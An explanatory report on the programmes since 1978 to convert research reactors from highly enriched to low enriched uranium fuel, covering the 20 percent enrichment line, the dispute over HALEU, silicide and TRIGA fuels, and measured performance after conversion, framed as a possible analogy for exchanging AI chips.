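# Converting research reactors from highly enriched to low enriched uranium fuel, and whether AI chips could be exchanged the same way

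## Research reactors, enriched uranium and the 20 percent line

Operators run research reactors for the neutrons they produce, not for electricity. Designers built many of these reactors to use highly enriched uranium, which can also form the core of a nuclear weapon. Since 1978, a United States programme has helped operators around the world switch to low enriched uranium, which is much harder to turn into a weapon, without changing the work their reactors do. Dozens of operators have made the switch.

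Their example raises the question of whether owners of AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, would exchange them for new ones. The new chips would do the same work but contain a mechanism that lets an outside party verify or limit their use. The answer depends partly on why reactor operators wanted the dangerous fuel and how safe the substitute is.

### What research reactors are for

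*Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), a National Academies study ordered by the US Congress, reports that training and education are the most common use of research reactors. Students and future power-plant operators can work directly on systems that are out of sight in a power plant, and instructors can simulate faults that nobody would stage at one. Any working reactor can be used for this, however low its power, and many are on university campuses.

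Other users put materials into the reactor. Mining companies, forensic laboratories and archaeologists send samples to find out which elements they contain. Neutrons make the elements briefly radioactive, and the gamma rays they then emit identify them. Neutrons also turn one element into another. Chip makers use this to convert a little of the silicon in a crystal into phosphorus, very evenly, for high-power electronics. Isotope producers use it to make molybdenum-99, whose decay product is the most widely used isotope in medicine. Engineers place steel and nuclear fuel in the core to see how radiation ages them. Scientists also guide neutrons out of the core through tubes and aim them at samples, because neutrons reveal light atoms such as hydrogen, which X-rays mostly miss, and respond to magnetism.

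Research reactor users need widely different levels of neutron flux, the number of neutrons that cross a square centimetre each second. Commercial production of short-lived medical isotopes requires a flux of around 10<sup>14</sup>, according to the National Academies committee. Californium-252, which operators use to start up reactors, requires about ten times more, because a nucleus has to capture several neutrons in quick succession. In 2016 only two reactors made it, the High Flux Isotope Reactor in Tennessee and SM-3 in Dimitrovgrad, Russia. Materials testing also needs a high flux, because even a test reactor with twenty times a power plant's flux takes three years to reproduce the neutron exposure that a steel component receives over 60 years in the plant.

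Particle accelerators can also produce neutrons. A strong pulsed accelerator source performs about as well as a high-flux reactor for many beam experiments, but generally not for producing isotopes or testing materials. The committee concluded that no other kind of neutron source could take over all of these uses. Operators who gave up highly enriched uranium would therefore need a different fuel, because they could rarely replace the reactor itself.

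### Why highly enriched fuel suited them

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does little to sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment is the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Commercial power plants mostly run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Low enriched uranium (LEU) is enriched to less than 20 percent, highly enriched uranium (HEU) to 20 percent or more, and weapon-grade HEU to about 90 percent or more. The LEU that replaces HEU in research reactors is usually enriched to 19.75 percent, just under the 20 percent line. Reactor engineers call LEU in this upper range "high-assay" low enriched uranium, or HALEU.

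A reactor core needs a certain amount of uranium-235 to sustain a chain reaction and to run for a useful time before refuelling. *Using Low-Enriched Uranium in Research Reactors* (Travelli, 1994) explains that this amount has to stay nearly constant when enrichment is lowered, so the added uranium-238 increases the total uranium in the core. Each gram of uranium-235 comes with less than a tenth of a gram of uranium-238 at 93 percent enrichment, but with about four grams at 19.75 percent. The same core then has to hold nearly five times as much uranium, in metal plates one or two millimetres thick with cooling water running between them. Unless fuel makers can raise the uranium density, the core has to grow or the reactor's performance has to drop.

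A reactor's neutron output rises with its power, so a smaller core running at the same power has a higher flux, meaning that more neutrons cross each square centimetre every second. The FRM-II reactor in Munich, whose core is a single compact fuel element, reaches a higher peak flux of slow neutrons at 20 megawatts than Russia's MIR.M1 does at 100.

The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, ran at 200 watts in 1942. Within about twenty years, designers had raised the flux of research reactors nearly a billionfold, and the National Academies committee credited much of that rise to the availability of HEU. Flux has hardly increased since the mid-1960s, because operators cannot remove the heat beyond a certain power density, a limit unrelated to enrichment. Scientists had built their experiments around the high flux that HEU helped reactors reach.

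### How HEU reached civilian sites

The first reactors exported under Atoms for Peace, the US programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries, ran on uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, reviewed the history and rationale of that limit in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors* (2006), which dates the US decision to permit HEU exports to 1958. American reactors were already using HEU by then. Designers of more advanced reactors wanted a higher flux. A denser LEU fuel might have provided it, but developing one would have taken money, and HEU was already available. HEU became the usual fuel, even at some reactors that had started on LEU.

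The Soviet Union supplied reactors to its own partners in the same years, and the Arms Control Association's *Global Cleanout* describes the two efforts as rivals. Soviet suppliers came to export fuel enriched to about 80 percent and later reduced the enrichment to 36 percent, which is still HEU. In 1994 Travelli counted about 313 research reactors in 67 countries. Nearly half used HEU, either as fuel or in the samples they irradiated.

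The civilian stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU) was small by military standards. In *On the Importance of Ending the Use of HEU*, Glaser and von Hippel (2002) put it at roughly 20 tonnes, compared with 1,360 to 2,140 tonnes in military hands. In 2007, naval reactors needed more than 3,100 kilograms of HEU a year and research reactors more than 750, according to *HEU Fuel Cycle Inventories and Progress on Global Minimization* (2008). But Glaser and von Hippel estimated that the 20 tonnes of civilian HEU was enough for about a thousand weapons, and it was spread over perhaps a hundred or more sites. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that handles nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, estimated in 2004 that 128 research reactors and associated facilities each held at least 20 kilograms. The Arms Control Association pointed out that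 many of them were in cities and had only modest security.

### Fresh fuel, used fuel and critical assemblies

A kilogram of HEU is less worrying after it has been heavily irradiated in a reactor. Fresh fuel, which has never been in a running reactor, is only weakly radioactive, and people can handle it without heavy shielding. After months in a core, fission products make the fuel intensely radioactive. Analysts call this the radiation barrier, because it endangers anyone who comes near without protection and forces anyone who wants the uranium to process the fuel behind shielding.

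Glaser and von Hippel gave two reasons why used fuel stays on the list: its radiation barrier weakens over years in storage, and its uranium remains highly enriched. Fuel that starts at 93 percent and loses 40 percent of its uranium-235 in the reactor is still at 81 percent when it comes out. Operators with no way to dispose of used fuel were therefore accumulating a stock that became easier to approach over time.

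Critical assemblies are especially hard to secure. They are mock-ups of reactor cores that physicists run at almost no power to check how a design will behave, so they consume hardly any fuel. After years of experiments, the material has nearly its original enrichment and almost no radiation barrier, and researchers routinely take it out and rearrange it by hand. Some lightly used research reactors pose a similar problem, since a small training reactor may burn very little uranium in its lifetime. Ranking facilities by reactor power can therefore understate the risk at those with modest scientific output, which may hold some of the most sensitive material.

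A terrorist group could steal highly enriched fuel, or the government that owns the reactor could divert it. Iraq is the standard example of diversion. In 1991, as Glaser recounts, its government planned a crash programme to divert 80 percent enriched fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, although the fuel was under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspection. Inspectors can detect such a diversion, and fear of detection may deter it, but they cannot physically stop it. This is the main argument for changing the material itself instead of guarding it better, since a thief or a government that breaks its promises would then obtain something much less useful for making a weapon.

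### Why the line runs at 20 percent

People outside the US government seem unsure how officials chose the 20 percent line, and the *Editor's Note* (2006) that introduced Glaser's article in *Science & Global Security* called its origins "somewhat obscure". Glaser found the idea in use by 1955. At the first Atoms for Peace conference, in Geneva that August, the American physicist Alvin Weinberg told delegates that US laboratories had just tested samples of 20 percent enriched fuel of a type that foreign countries might receive. The IAEA later adopted the same figure. It classifies HEU as "direct-use" material, and LEU as material that must be further enriched or transmuted before it can be made into a nuclear explosive.

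The physical case for a line somewhere in this region starts with critical mass, the smallest quantity of a material that can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Critical mass rises steeply as enrichment falls. By Glaser's calculations, the critical mass of uranium enriched to 45 percent is about three and a half times that of weapon-grade uranium, and at 19.75 percent it is about fifteen times. Other properties also become less suitable for weapons, and the simplest kind of weapon becomes impractical. But these changes are gradual, so uranium just above 20 percent is much like uranium just below it.

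Lowering the enrichment of reactor fuel reduces the risk from the uranium but increases the risk from plutonium, which is also a weapon material, so the lowest possible enrichment is not the best. Less enriched fuel contains more uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons in the reactor and partly turns into plutonium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, compares the two risks to a see-saw. HEU fuel is dangerous even before it is used but produces almost no plutonium, while fuel close to natural uranium is harmless when fresh but leaves a good deal of plutonium behind.

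In his article, Glaser tried to find the balance point. He modelled a typical 30-megawatt materials test reactor that runs 300 days a year and varied the enrichment of its fuel from 93 percent down to 5 percent, keeping the density of uranium-235 constant so that each version would do about the same job. For each enrichment level, he calculated how much fresh uranium the reactor would need in a year and how much plutonium its used fuel would contain. He then combined these amounts into one index of "strategic value", which measures each material's amount relative to its critical mass and gives uranium less value as its quality falls.

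He ran the comparison for more than one kind of adversary. For an adversary with only basic skills, who can use the uranium but not the plutonium, fuel enriched to 45 percent has about a quarter of the value of weapon-grade fuel, and fuel at 20 percent or below has practically none. The table shows the results for a more capable state that could use both materials, with the index rescaled so that weapon-grade fuel equals 100.

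| Enrichment of the fuel | Fresh uranium needed per year | Plutonium in a year's used fuel | Index for a capable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 31 kg | 0.08 kg | 100 |
| 45% | 62 kg | 0.52 kg | 30 |
| 30% | 91 kg | 0.77 kg | 17 |
| 19.75% | 136 kg | 1.07 kg | 11 |
| 10% | 255 kg | 1.80 kg | 12 |
| 5% | 463 kg | 3.02 kg | 19 |

The index is lowest between 15 and 20 percent enrichment. Going from weapon-grade fuel to 19.75 percent reduces its value by almost 90 percent, but going much lower raises it somewhat as plutonium becomes the main contributor. Glaser also considered a state with a small enrichment plant that could use the reactor's fuel as a starting material. For the smallest plants, the index is again lowest near 20 percent, and this minimum shifts to lower enrichment levels as plant size increases.

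Glaser said he was responding to renewed interest at the time in fueling new research reactors with uranium enriched to between 20 and 50 percent, and his numbers are strong evidence against doing so. They are much weaker evidence for choosing 19.75 percent over 10. The two differ by a single point on an index that, as Glaser says himself, rests on heavily simplified assumptions. Using 10 percent fuel would be harder for the operator, because it would have to hold about twice as much uranium in the same space. Since the index changes little over this range, the upper end is a sensible place for the limit if the aim is to get reactors to convert at all. Glaser's conclusion that the analysis confirmed the usefulness of the existing limit is a fair one.

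### The dispute over material just below the line

All of Glaser's figures refer to the fuel that one research reactor uses in a year. The quantities are far larger in the new types of power reactor that many companies now want to build. These would run on HALEU, most of them at 19.75 percent, and a single one may contain hundreds or thousands of kilograms of it. In *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, published in *Science*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argue that this could be enough for a weapon, and that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20 percent.

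Part of their case is historical. In 1954, they report, the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied uranium of various enrichments because the government was about to export research reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran both military and civilian nuclear energy, concluded that no quantity of uranium enriched below 10 percent was usable in a weapon, but that between 10 and 20 percent the material had "weapon significance" if there was enough of it. The commission allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20 percent, partly because reactors with lower enrichment would cost more, but required that the amounts stay small.

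US regulators later dropped the condition on quantity from the domestic rules. Security regulations that followed a study in the mid-1960s exempted any amount of uranium enriched below 20 percent, and in 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put the same figure into its rule on physical protection. The reasons remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest some plausible ones: hardly anyone used HALEU outside research reactors, regulators thought thieves were unlikely to strike several of those reactors at once, and the industry representatives who advised the commission expected power plants to run on plutonium, which would make HALEU a minor worry by comparison. That expectation proved wrong, and HALEU may now come into large-scale use, with help from US subsidies that include $700 million in 2022 and $2.72 billion since.

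They ask Congress to order a new review by weapons-laboratory experts and to have independent scientists with security clearances check it. Based on present information, they would limit power-reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 percent enrichment. They want large quantities of any more highly enriched fuel to receive Category I protection, the standard for HEU and plutonium, which requires guards to prevent theft. The current standard for HALEU requires only that theft be detected early.

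The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in an open letter that its reviewers remained unconvinced. It wrote that research reactors had run on HALEU for over sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion or misuse. It also argued that a finite critical mass does not make a material usable in practice, that building a weapon from HALEU would be very complex and for some fuel types impossible, and that the United States should not change an international threshold on its own. It particularly objected to the claim that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb". Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, were also unconvinced. They would set the limit by weighing risk against benefit, and they think a lower limit would harm nuclear technology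 more than Kemp and colleagues allow.

The sixty-year record is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from research reactors, each with a modest amount of fuel. Kemp and colleagues agree that those amounts are too small to be practical for a weapon. They are concerned about cores many times larger, for which there is little record. The society's technical objection is harder to judge from outside, because both sides rely on unclassified approximations and the decisive data are secret. Hruby (2025) did not settle the dispute in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*. She wrote that reactor type, enrichment, quantity and the form of the fuel all matter, that the NNSA had regularly evaluated HALEU risks in largely classified reports, and that it was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies.

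Lyman, one of the five, has since returned to the point about protection in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025), which argues that the terrorism and proliferation effects of a move to HALEU have had too little attention. US policy has meanwhile moved towards more HALEU. According to the NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the agency's nonproliferation office now dilutes surplus military HEU to HALEU for industry.

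Converting research reactors still makes sense, because in the quantities they use, LEU of 19.75 percent is a far poorer weapon material than the HEU it replaces. Frank von Hippel, who co-wrote the 2024 article, had urged conversion for years, and the two positions are consistent. But LEU's safety depends partly on how much of it is in one place, and the definition of LEU sets no limit on quantity.

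### The programmes since 1978

By the 1970s research reactors depended for their fuel on an international civilian trade in HEU, with fabrication plants, storage sites and shipments between them. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, traces the US conversion programme to the recognition that this network was a proliferation risk. In 1978 the Department of Energy set up the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme (RERTR) and made Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, its technical lead. Argonne was to develop LEU fuels that could replace HEU without significantly worsening a reactor's performance, cost or safety.

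Soviet engineers began a similar effort the same year because their own government was uneasy about exporting HEU. The Americans learned of it only in March 1993, when a delegation visited Moscow. Travelli reported that the Soviet programme had completed its 36 percent fuel and that work on fuels below 20 percent had stopped in 1988. The two sides signed a cooperation agreement in July 1993, which opened the way to converting Soviet-supplied reactors.

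The attacks of September 2001 made the subject more urgent, since terrorists who could not enrich uranium might still steal HEU. In May 2004 the US government created the Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI), which combined conversion with removing HEU from civilian sites and protecting what remained. Conversions then sped up, partly because there was more money, as the National Academies committee noted. In January 2015 the NNSA reorganised again and moved the work to a new Office of Material Management and Minimization (M3), where the conversion programme continued largely intact. The NNSA still supplies both HALEU and HEU as fuel for research reactors in the United States and abroad, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

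## The rule that a converted reactor must work as well as before

From 1978 to 1980, experts from many countries took part in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), which studied how civilian nuclear energy might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. They recommended that research reactors use fuel enriched to 20 percent or less, with 45 percent as a temporary level for reactors that could not yet use such fuel. They also agreed on how much an operator should have to give up to make the change.

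### The criteria of 1980 and the American test

Under the INFCE criteria, which the National Academies committee quotes in its 2016 report, a converted reactor's safety margins and fuel reliability had to be no lower than with the existing HEU design. Losses in performance and increases in operating costs could be no more than marginal.

A safety margin is the distance between a reactor's normal operation and the conditions in which its fuel would overheat or its power would rise out of control. INFCE gave flux per unit of power as an example of performance. By that measure, a reactor that needs more power to reach its old flux has lost performance, even if its users notice no difference.

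The US conversion programme later turned these criteria into a test for each fuel assembly, the bundle of plates or rods that operators load and unload as one unit. The assembly must be qualified, commercially available and suitable for the particular reactor.

A qualified assembly has passed irradiation tests, and a regulator can license it based on how it behaved in them. Qualification saves operators a great deal of work. Once the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has approved a fuel, a reactor's owner can cite that approval and only has to address questions specific to the reactor, according to the National Research Council's *Progress, Challenges, and Opportunities for Converting U.S. and Russian Research Reactors* (2012).

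"Commercially available" means that a manufacturer sells the assembly. A reactor needs new assemblies for as long as it runs, so a few good laboratory samples are not enough if no factory can produce the fuel at a reasonable price.

A suitable LEU assembly meets the reactor's safety criteria and lasts about as long as the HEU assembly it replaces, so the operator uses no more assemblies each year. When LEU and HEU assemblies cost about the same, the number used each year largely determines the fuel bill. The reactor must also be able to continue its mission without significant loss of technical or economic performance. Even if an assembly meets all these requirements, the operator and the regulator must still accept it.

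The programme needed that agreement. The National Academies committee wrote that the programme's principles were meant to encourage operators and regulators to cooperate, and that operators and users would not have supported conversion without a high priority on performance. Many American reactor owners initially resisted, and told the NRC that they would rather add security measures at their facilities. Those measures would not have affected their experiments, while a new fuel could have disrupted all of them.

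Nobody put a number on "marginal". An article in Nuclear Engineering International from about 2000 gave interpretations ranging from zero to 20 percent or more at Argonne, with 5 percent for Munich's FRM-II. Many operators who converted had accepted a loss of 15 percent. They included the operator of FRG-1, a 5-megawatt reactor that switched to LEU in 1991 and cost about $14 million a year to run. The article's author, who wanted penalties for those who had not converted, took 15 percent of that sum and concluded that FRG-1 had been spending $2.1 million a year on nonproliferation, while reactors that kept HEU had a competitive advantage.

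The calculation probably overstates the cost, because it assumes that users would have paid for every lost neutron. But the complaint about competition is reasonable, because scientists can take their experiments to another reactor. An operator who accepts a lower neutron flux when others refuse to may lose users.

### How much more uranium the fuel must hold

The National Academies committee gave a rough calculation of what the rule requires of the fuel. It starts from the nearly fivefold increase in total uranium that keeps the uranium-235 constant when enrichment falls from 93 to 19.75 percent:

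93 ÷ 19.75 = 4.7

Equal uranium-235 is not quite enough, so the committee multiplied this ratio by a penalty factor of between 1.2 and 2.0, depending on the reactor. The factor covers several losses. The added uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and other elements in the new fuel may absorb more of them. Molybdenum, for example, captures ten times as many slow neutrons as aluminium. Some operators also need to increase the reactor's power to restore the flux at their experiments, and they need more uranium-235 to run for the same time at higher power. The result is a range:

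4.7 × 1.2 = 5.6 and 4.7 × 2.0 = 9.4

Replacing one kilogram of HEU therefore takes between 5.6 and 9.4 kilograms of LEU. The committee noted that this simple estimate leaves out the contribution of plutonium, which forms in the fuel and partly fissions there, and assumes that the fuel keeps the same shape.

Earlier estimates of the penalty were lower. Snelgrove (1987), who coordinated engineering applications for the US programme at Argonne, estimated the extra uranium-235 at 10 to 15 percent. The committee's factor is probably larger in part because it includes the option of higher power, which the US and Russian programmes did not consider for their early conversions.

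In a low-enriched design for the Georgia Tech Research Reactor in Atlanta, for example, the uranium-235 in each assembly rises from 188 grams to 225, or about 20 percent, according to Argonne National Laboratory's summary table. Dividing by the enrichment gives the total uranium, which rises from about 202 grams to about 1,139, a factor of 5.6 and at the bottom of the committee's range. The designers kept the fuel layer 0.51 millimetres thick, but they had to raise its uranium density from 0.65 to 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre and put fuel in 18 plates per assembly instead of 16.

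### Why the fuel has to keep its shape

An operator could make room for the extra uranium by enlarging the core, but the equal-performance rule makes this difficult. Cooling water runs through narrow channels between the fuel plates, and engineers trust their flow calculations because they have checked them against years of operation with the same plates and channels. If the new fuel has the same outer surface and leaves the same gaps, most of the existing safety analysis remains valid. The safety analysis in the University of Michigan's *Utilization of Low Enrichment Uranium (LEU) Fuel in the Ford Nuclear Reactor* (1979) left out a detailed study of heat transfer because the fuel and channels had the same dimensions as those already in use.

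The whole core also has to stay the same size, because the beam tubes and irradiation positions around it are fixed. A wider core would push into them, and a taller one would spread the neutrons over more space. Designers sometimes change the geometry anyway. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, removed the small cooling fins from their reactor's planned LEU plates. But each change requires more analysis, and the programme advised changing as little as possible.

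The extra uranium therefore has to fit into the space the HEU occupied. HEU fuel left some room for this, because designers had never needed to pack such highly enriched uranium tightly.

### Dispersion fuel and its limit

Most research reactor plates contain dispersion fuel, small particles of a uranium compound scattered through aluminium. Engineers call this mixture the "meat" of the plate. A layer of aluminium alloy, the cladding, covers both sides of the meat and keeps radioactive fission products out of the cooling water.

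To make a plate, workers mix the uranium powder with aluminium powder and press it into a block. They set the block in an aluminium frame, weld covers on both sides, and roll the package until it is thin. They then heat it for an hour to check for blisters, which would mean the layers had not bonded, and X-ray it to check that the uranium is evenly spread.

Fuel makers can raise the uranium density by packing in more particles, but only until the particles take up about 50 to 55 percent of the meat's volume. Beyond that, production becomes more complicated and more plates fail inspection. Well above 55 percent, the meat contains too little aluminium to control how the plate conducts heat and responds to stress, so the plate is more likely to fail in the reactor.

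Problems start even before that limit. Snelgrove described one that fabricators call "dogboning". A meat with many particles is harder than the frame around it, so rolling leaves its ends thicker than its middle, like a bone. This thins the cladding over the ends, and the extra uranium there produces more heat. Fabricators solved this by using a stronger aluminium alloy for the frame or tapering the ends of the block before rolling. Tighter packing also pushes more particles into the cladding and lets more stray to the edges of the plate, where no fuel should be.

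Thickening the meat also adds uranium, if the cladding can be thinner or the channels narrower. Designers preparing the conversion of the RPI, a 1-megawatt research reactor in Portugal, found that it would need 17 LEU assemblies with the old meat thickness to run for ten years, but only 13 if the meat was 0.1 millimetres thicker.

### Silicide fuel

In 1978, the densest uranium aluminide fuels in use contained 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre of meat, and the densest uranium oxide fuels contained 1.3. The conversion programme raised these densities to about 2.4 and 3.2 grams, the most that fabricators could manage. This was enough for some reactors, but others needed a compound with more uranium in each particle.

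France's atomic energy commission had developed one alternative, "caramel" fuel, which consisted of small wafers of uranium dioxide in separate compartments of a plate. The fuel ran well in the OSIRIS reactor at only 7 percent enrichment, but other manufacturers would have needed an entirely new production process. The American programme preferred a compound that manufacturers could roll into plates with their existing equipment, and settled on a uranium silicide, U<sub>3</sub>Si<sub>2</sub>.

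By Snelgrove's figures, a cubic centimetre of silicide weighs 12.2 grams, of which about 11.3 grams are uranium. The same volume of aluminide holds less than half as much uranium. In a plate with 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre of meat, silicide particles therefore need to fill only about 43 percent of the meat, well below the limit.

Argonne next tested how silicide behaved in a reactor. Fission produces gases that collect in bubbles and make the fuel swell, and a swollen plate can narrow the cooling channel beside it or crack its cladding. Argonne started with miniature plates, then tested six full-size elements in the Oak Ridge Research Reactor in Tennessee, two each from an American, a French and a German manufacturer. Three of them stayed in until they had used up about 80 percent of their uranium-235. Even in the most heavily irradiated regions, the plates thickened by at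 most about a tenth of a millimetre, because the bubbles in U<sub>3</sub>Si<sub>2</sub> stayed tiny and evenly spread. When technicians later heated used plates, blisters appeared at 550 to 575 degrees Celsius, at least as high as for the HEU fuels of the time.

Testing six elements could not show how a whole core of silicide fuel would behave, so the programme loaded a full core into the same 30-megawatt reactor. Argonne National Laboratory's *The Whole-Core LEU U3Si2-Al Fuel Demonstration* lists the safe use of factory-made fuel, with 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre and an average burnup above 50 percent, among the project's main aims. Argonne concluded that the demonstration had met its goals.

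In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the evidence, relying mainly on Argonne's own reports. Its *Safety evaluation report related to the evaluation of low-enriched uranium silicide-aluminum dispersion fuel* (NUREG-1313) found that manufacturers could make silicide plates suitable for research and test reactors at densities up to 4.8 grams per cubic centimetre. According to the later *Report on U3Si2-Al dispersion fuel for high-power research reactors*, the approval applied only at the power level that the demonstration tests had covered.

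INFCE had predicted that 90 percent or more of research reactors could go below 20 percent enrichment if someone developed advanced fuels. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, silicide brought the share to as much as 95 percent. Many medium-power reactors converted with it, but the most powerful ones could not, and their operators had to wait for denser fuels, mainly uranium-molybdenum alloys.

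### TRIGA and Russian fuels

TRIGA reactors, training and research reactors designed by the American company General Atomics, use fuel rods instead of plates. Each rod is a metal tube containing a solid mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride. The company started developing a denser version of this fuel before the conversion programme began, and eventually reached 3.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre.

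The programme irradiated three versions of the fuel, called 20/20, 30/20 and 45/20. The first number is the percentage of uranium by weight, and the second means that the uranium is enriched to about 20 percent. The 30/20 version went into several converted TRIGA reactors, including those at Oregon State University and the University of Wisconsin. It also contains a little erbium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. The erbium holds back the chain reaction while the fuel is new and gradually burns away as the uranium does, so the core can start with more uranium and last longer. The NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* lists silicide and the TRIGA fuel as earlier successes of this kind.

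Russian manufacturers instead kept uranium dioxide, the compound they already used in aluminium, for the reactors that the Soviet Union had exported, and raised its density without changing the shape of the fuel. Their VVR-M2 assembly, at 2.5 grams per cubic centimetre, went to reactors in Hungary, Vietnam and Romania, and their IRT-4M, at 3.0 grams, to the Czech Republic, Uzbekistan and Libya. Yuri Cherepnin, who presented this work at the workshop that the National Research Council summarised, said that these LEU fuels could reduce the neutron flux by up to about 15 percent and make refuelling more frequent. He gave this as a reason to develop denser fuel.

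### Performance before and after

Oregon State University switched its 1.1-megawatt TRIGA reactor from 70 percent enriched fuel to LEU in 2008. *Going from HEU to LEU* (Keller and Reese, 2009) reports measurements from the positions where users place their samples. It distinguishes thermal neutrons, which have slowed to the speeds at which they most readily cause fission, from faster epithermal ones. The table gives peak fluxes in trillions (10<sup>12</sup>) of neutrons per square centimetre per second, and the changes calculated from them.

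| Position | Thermal, HEU | Thermal, LEU | Change | Epithermal, HEU | Epithermal, LEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube near the centre of the core | 11 | 5.5 | −50% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Second in-core tube (GRICIT) | 7.2 | 3.4 | −53% | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Rotating sample rack | 3.0 | 2.3 | −23% | 0.12 | 0.096 |
| Pneumatic sample tube | 10 | 8.3 | −17% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Thermal column | 0.08 | 0.07 | −13% | about 0 | about 0 |

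Keller and Reese summarised this as a drop of about 30 percent in thermal flux and a slight increase in fast and epithermal flux. The increase in epithermal flux appears only near the centre, where it is within the measurement error. Epithermal flux fell at the other positions where it was measurable, including by 70 percent in the pneumatic tube. Keller and Reese attributed the lower fast flux in that tube to extra water around its end, which slows neutrons down.

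Part of the thermal loss has little to do with enrichment. A reactor at a given power needs a fixed number of fissions per second, and the more uranium-235 it contains, the fewer slow neutrons it takes to cause them. The old HEU fuel had lost 14 percent of its uranium-235 over 30 years, so a fresh HEU core would also have had a lower flux than the worn one. But that difference seems too small to explain a 50 percent drop. Neutron absorption by uranium-238 and changes in the layout presumably account for some of the rest.

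Keller and Reese nevertheless judged that the reactor's research capabilities had not suffered significantly, apart from a four-month closure. The university had asked for extra erbium so that it could fill a larger core, which brought the fuel closer to the irradiation positions around it, and in their view this made up for the lower flux. The new core should also last at least 30 years longer than the old one would have. Experimenters who need thermal neutrons near the centre may disagree, because a sample there now takes about twice as long to receive the same dose. Under a literal reading of the INFCE criteria, this loss of flux per unit of power is hard to call marginal. The operator accepted the loss because it judged the reactor by its whole programme of work and its remaining life.

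Other reactors lost much less. *Evaluation of Irradiation Conditions after LVR-15 HEU to LEU Conversion* (Koleška, Vinš and colleagues, 2012) reports that thermal flux at the silicon-doping position of LVR-15, in the Czech Republic, fell by about 1 percent with the first full LEU core. It then rose by about 8 percent after the operators closed gaps in the beryllium reflector, which sends escaping neutrons back towards the core. A neutron beam for cancer-therapy experiments was slightly stronger in 2012 than with HEU in 2009. In the trap at the centre of the core, thermal flux averaged about a tenth less than in an earlier core that mixed the two fuels, although the trap's layout had also changed a little. Koleška and colleagues found no significant deterioration overall.

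The 2-megawatt reactor at the Rhode Island Nuclear Science Center even gained thermal flux after its conversion in 1993. *Thermal neutron measurements of the Rhode Island Nuclear Science Center reactor* (1995) records the increase at the beam ports and irradiation positions. The reactor's director, Tehan, attributed it to a more compact core, which leaked more neutrons to the experiments, and to new beryllium reflectors. The gain shows that an operator can use a conversion to make improvements that more than offset the penalty of switching to LEU. It doesn't show that LEU is the better fuel, because the same redesign might have helped an HEU core too.

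Conversion can also reduce quantities other than flux. NRAD, a small TRIGA reactor used for neutron radiography, had 60 fuel elements before and after its conversion. But TRTR's *NRAD HEU to LEU Conversion* (2024) reports that its excess reactivity at 250 kilowatts, the reserve that allows a reactor to keep running as its fuel wears out, fell from 93 cents to 17. (Reactor physicists measure reactivity in dollars and cents.) All these results come from people who ran the reactors or took part in the conversions, and they had some reason to describe the outcome favourably. However, their measurements are detailed enough for a reader to disagree with the summary, as at Oregon State.

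### The nine steps of a conversion

The National Academies committee divided a conversion into nine steps, based on the US programme's own scheme:

1. Decision makers and reactor operators negotiate, and a political decision follows to consider conversion.
2. Engineers carry out a feasibility study. They look for a suitable LEU assembly and compare the reactor's performance with both fuels.
3. The responsible authorities officially decide to convert.
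4. The operator and its advisers complete the detailed operational and safety analyses for the licence.
5. The regulator reviews the application.
6. The operator answers the regulator's questions.
7. The regulator grants a licence to convert.
8. A manufacturer produces the fuel.
9. The operator replaces the HEU with LEU.

According to the National Academies, the analyses in step 4 have three parts. One calculates the neutron flux throughout the new core, another checks that water can cool the core in normal operation and in accidents, and the last estimates what radioactive material might escape in an accident. An American operator also has to show whether switching from HEU to LEU makes any new kind of accident possible.

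Oregon State's conversion took almost three years of intensive work in all, by Keller and Reese's count. The university sent its safety report to the NRC in November 2007 and answered the last questions in June 2008. Its fuel arrived from France the same month, before the licence, because procurement runs in parallel with the other steps. The NRC issued the conversion order on 4 September, and the operators put the first LEU element into the core on 29 September. The chain reaction started on 7 October, and testing ended by 1 December.

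The hardest part of emptying the old core was removing graphite reflectors that had been in the reactor since 1967. They had swollen so much that they no longer fitted through the plate above them, so the staff had to take off the plate and pull the reflectors out with hand-operated snares.

Operators do not have to exchange all the fuel at once. The operators of LVR-15 ran a series of cores containing both fuels so the reactor could keep irradiating silicon and producing medical isotopes, and they finished the changeover in September 2011. At NRAD, the operators emptied the core and rebuilt it with LEU, mostly one four-element cluster at a time. They had predicted that the chain reaction would sustain itself with 52 elements, give or take four, and it did with 56.

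The committee concluded from the programme's estimates for each step that a conversion generally takes less than nine years. Individual projects also depend on government funding, the availability of shipping casks for the old fuel, and how heavily scientists use the reactor. The nine-year estimate excludes the time needed to develop and qualify a fuel, which for silicide was about ten years, from the start of the programme in 1978 to the NRC's approval in 1988.

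## Reactors for which no replacement fuel existed

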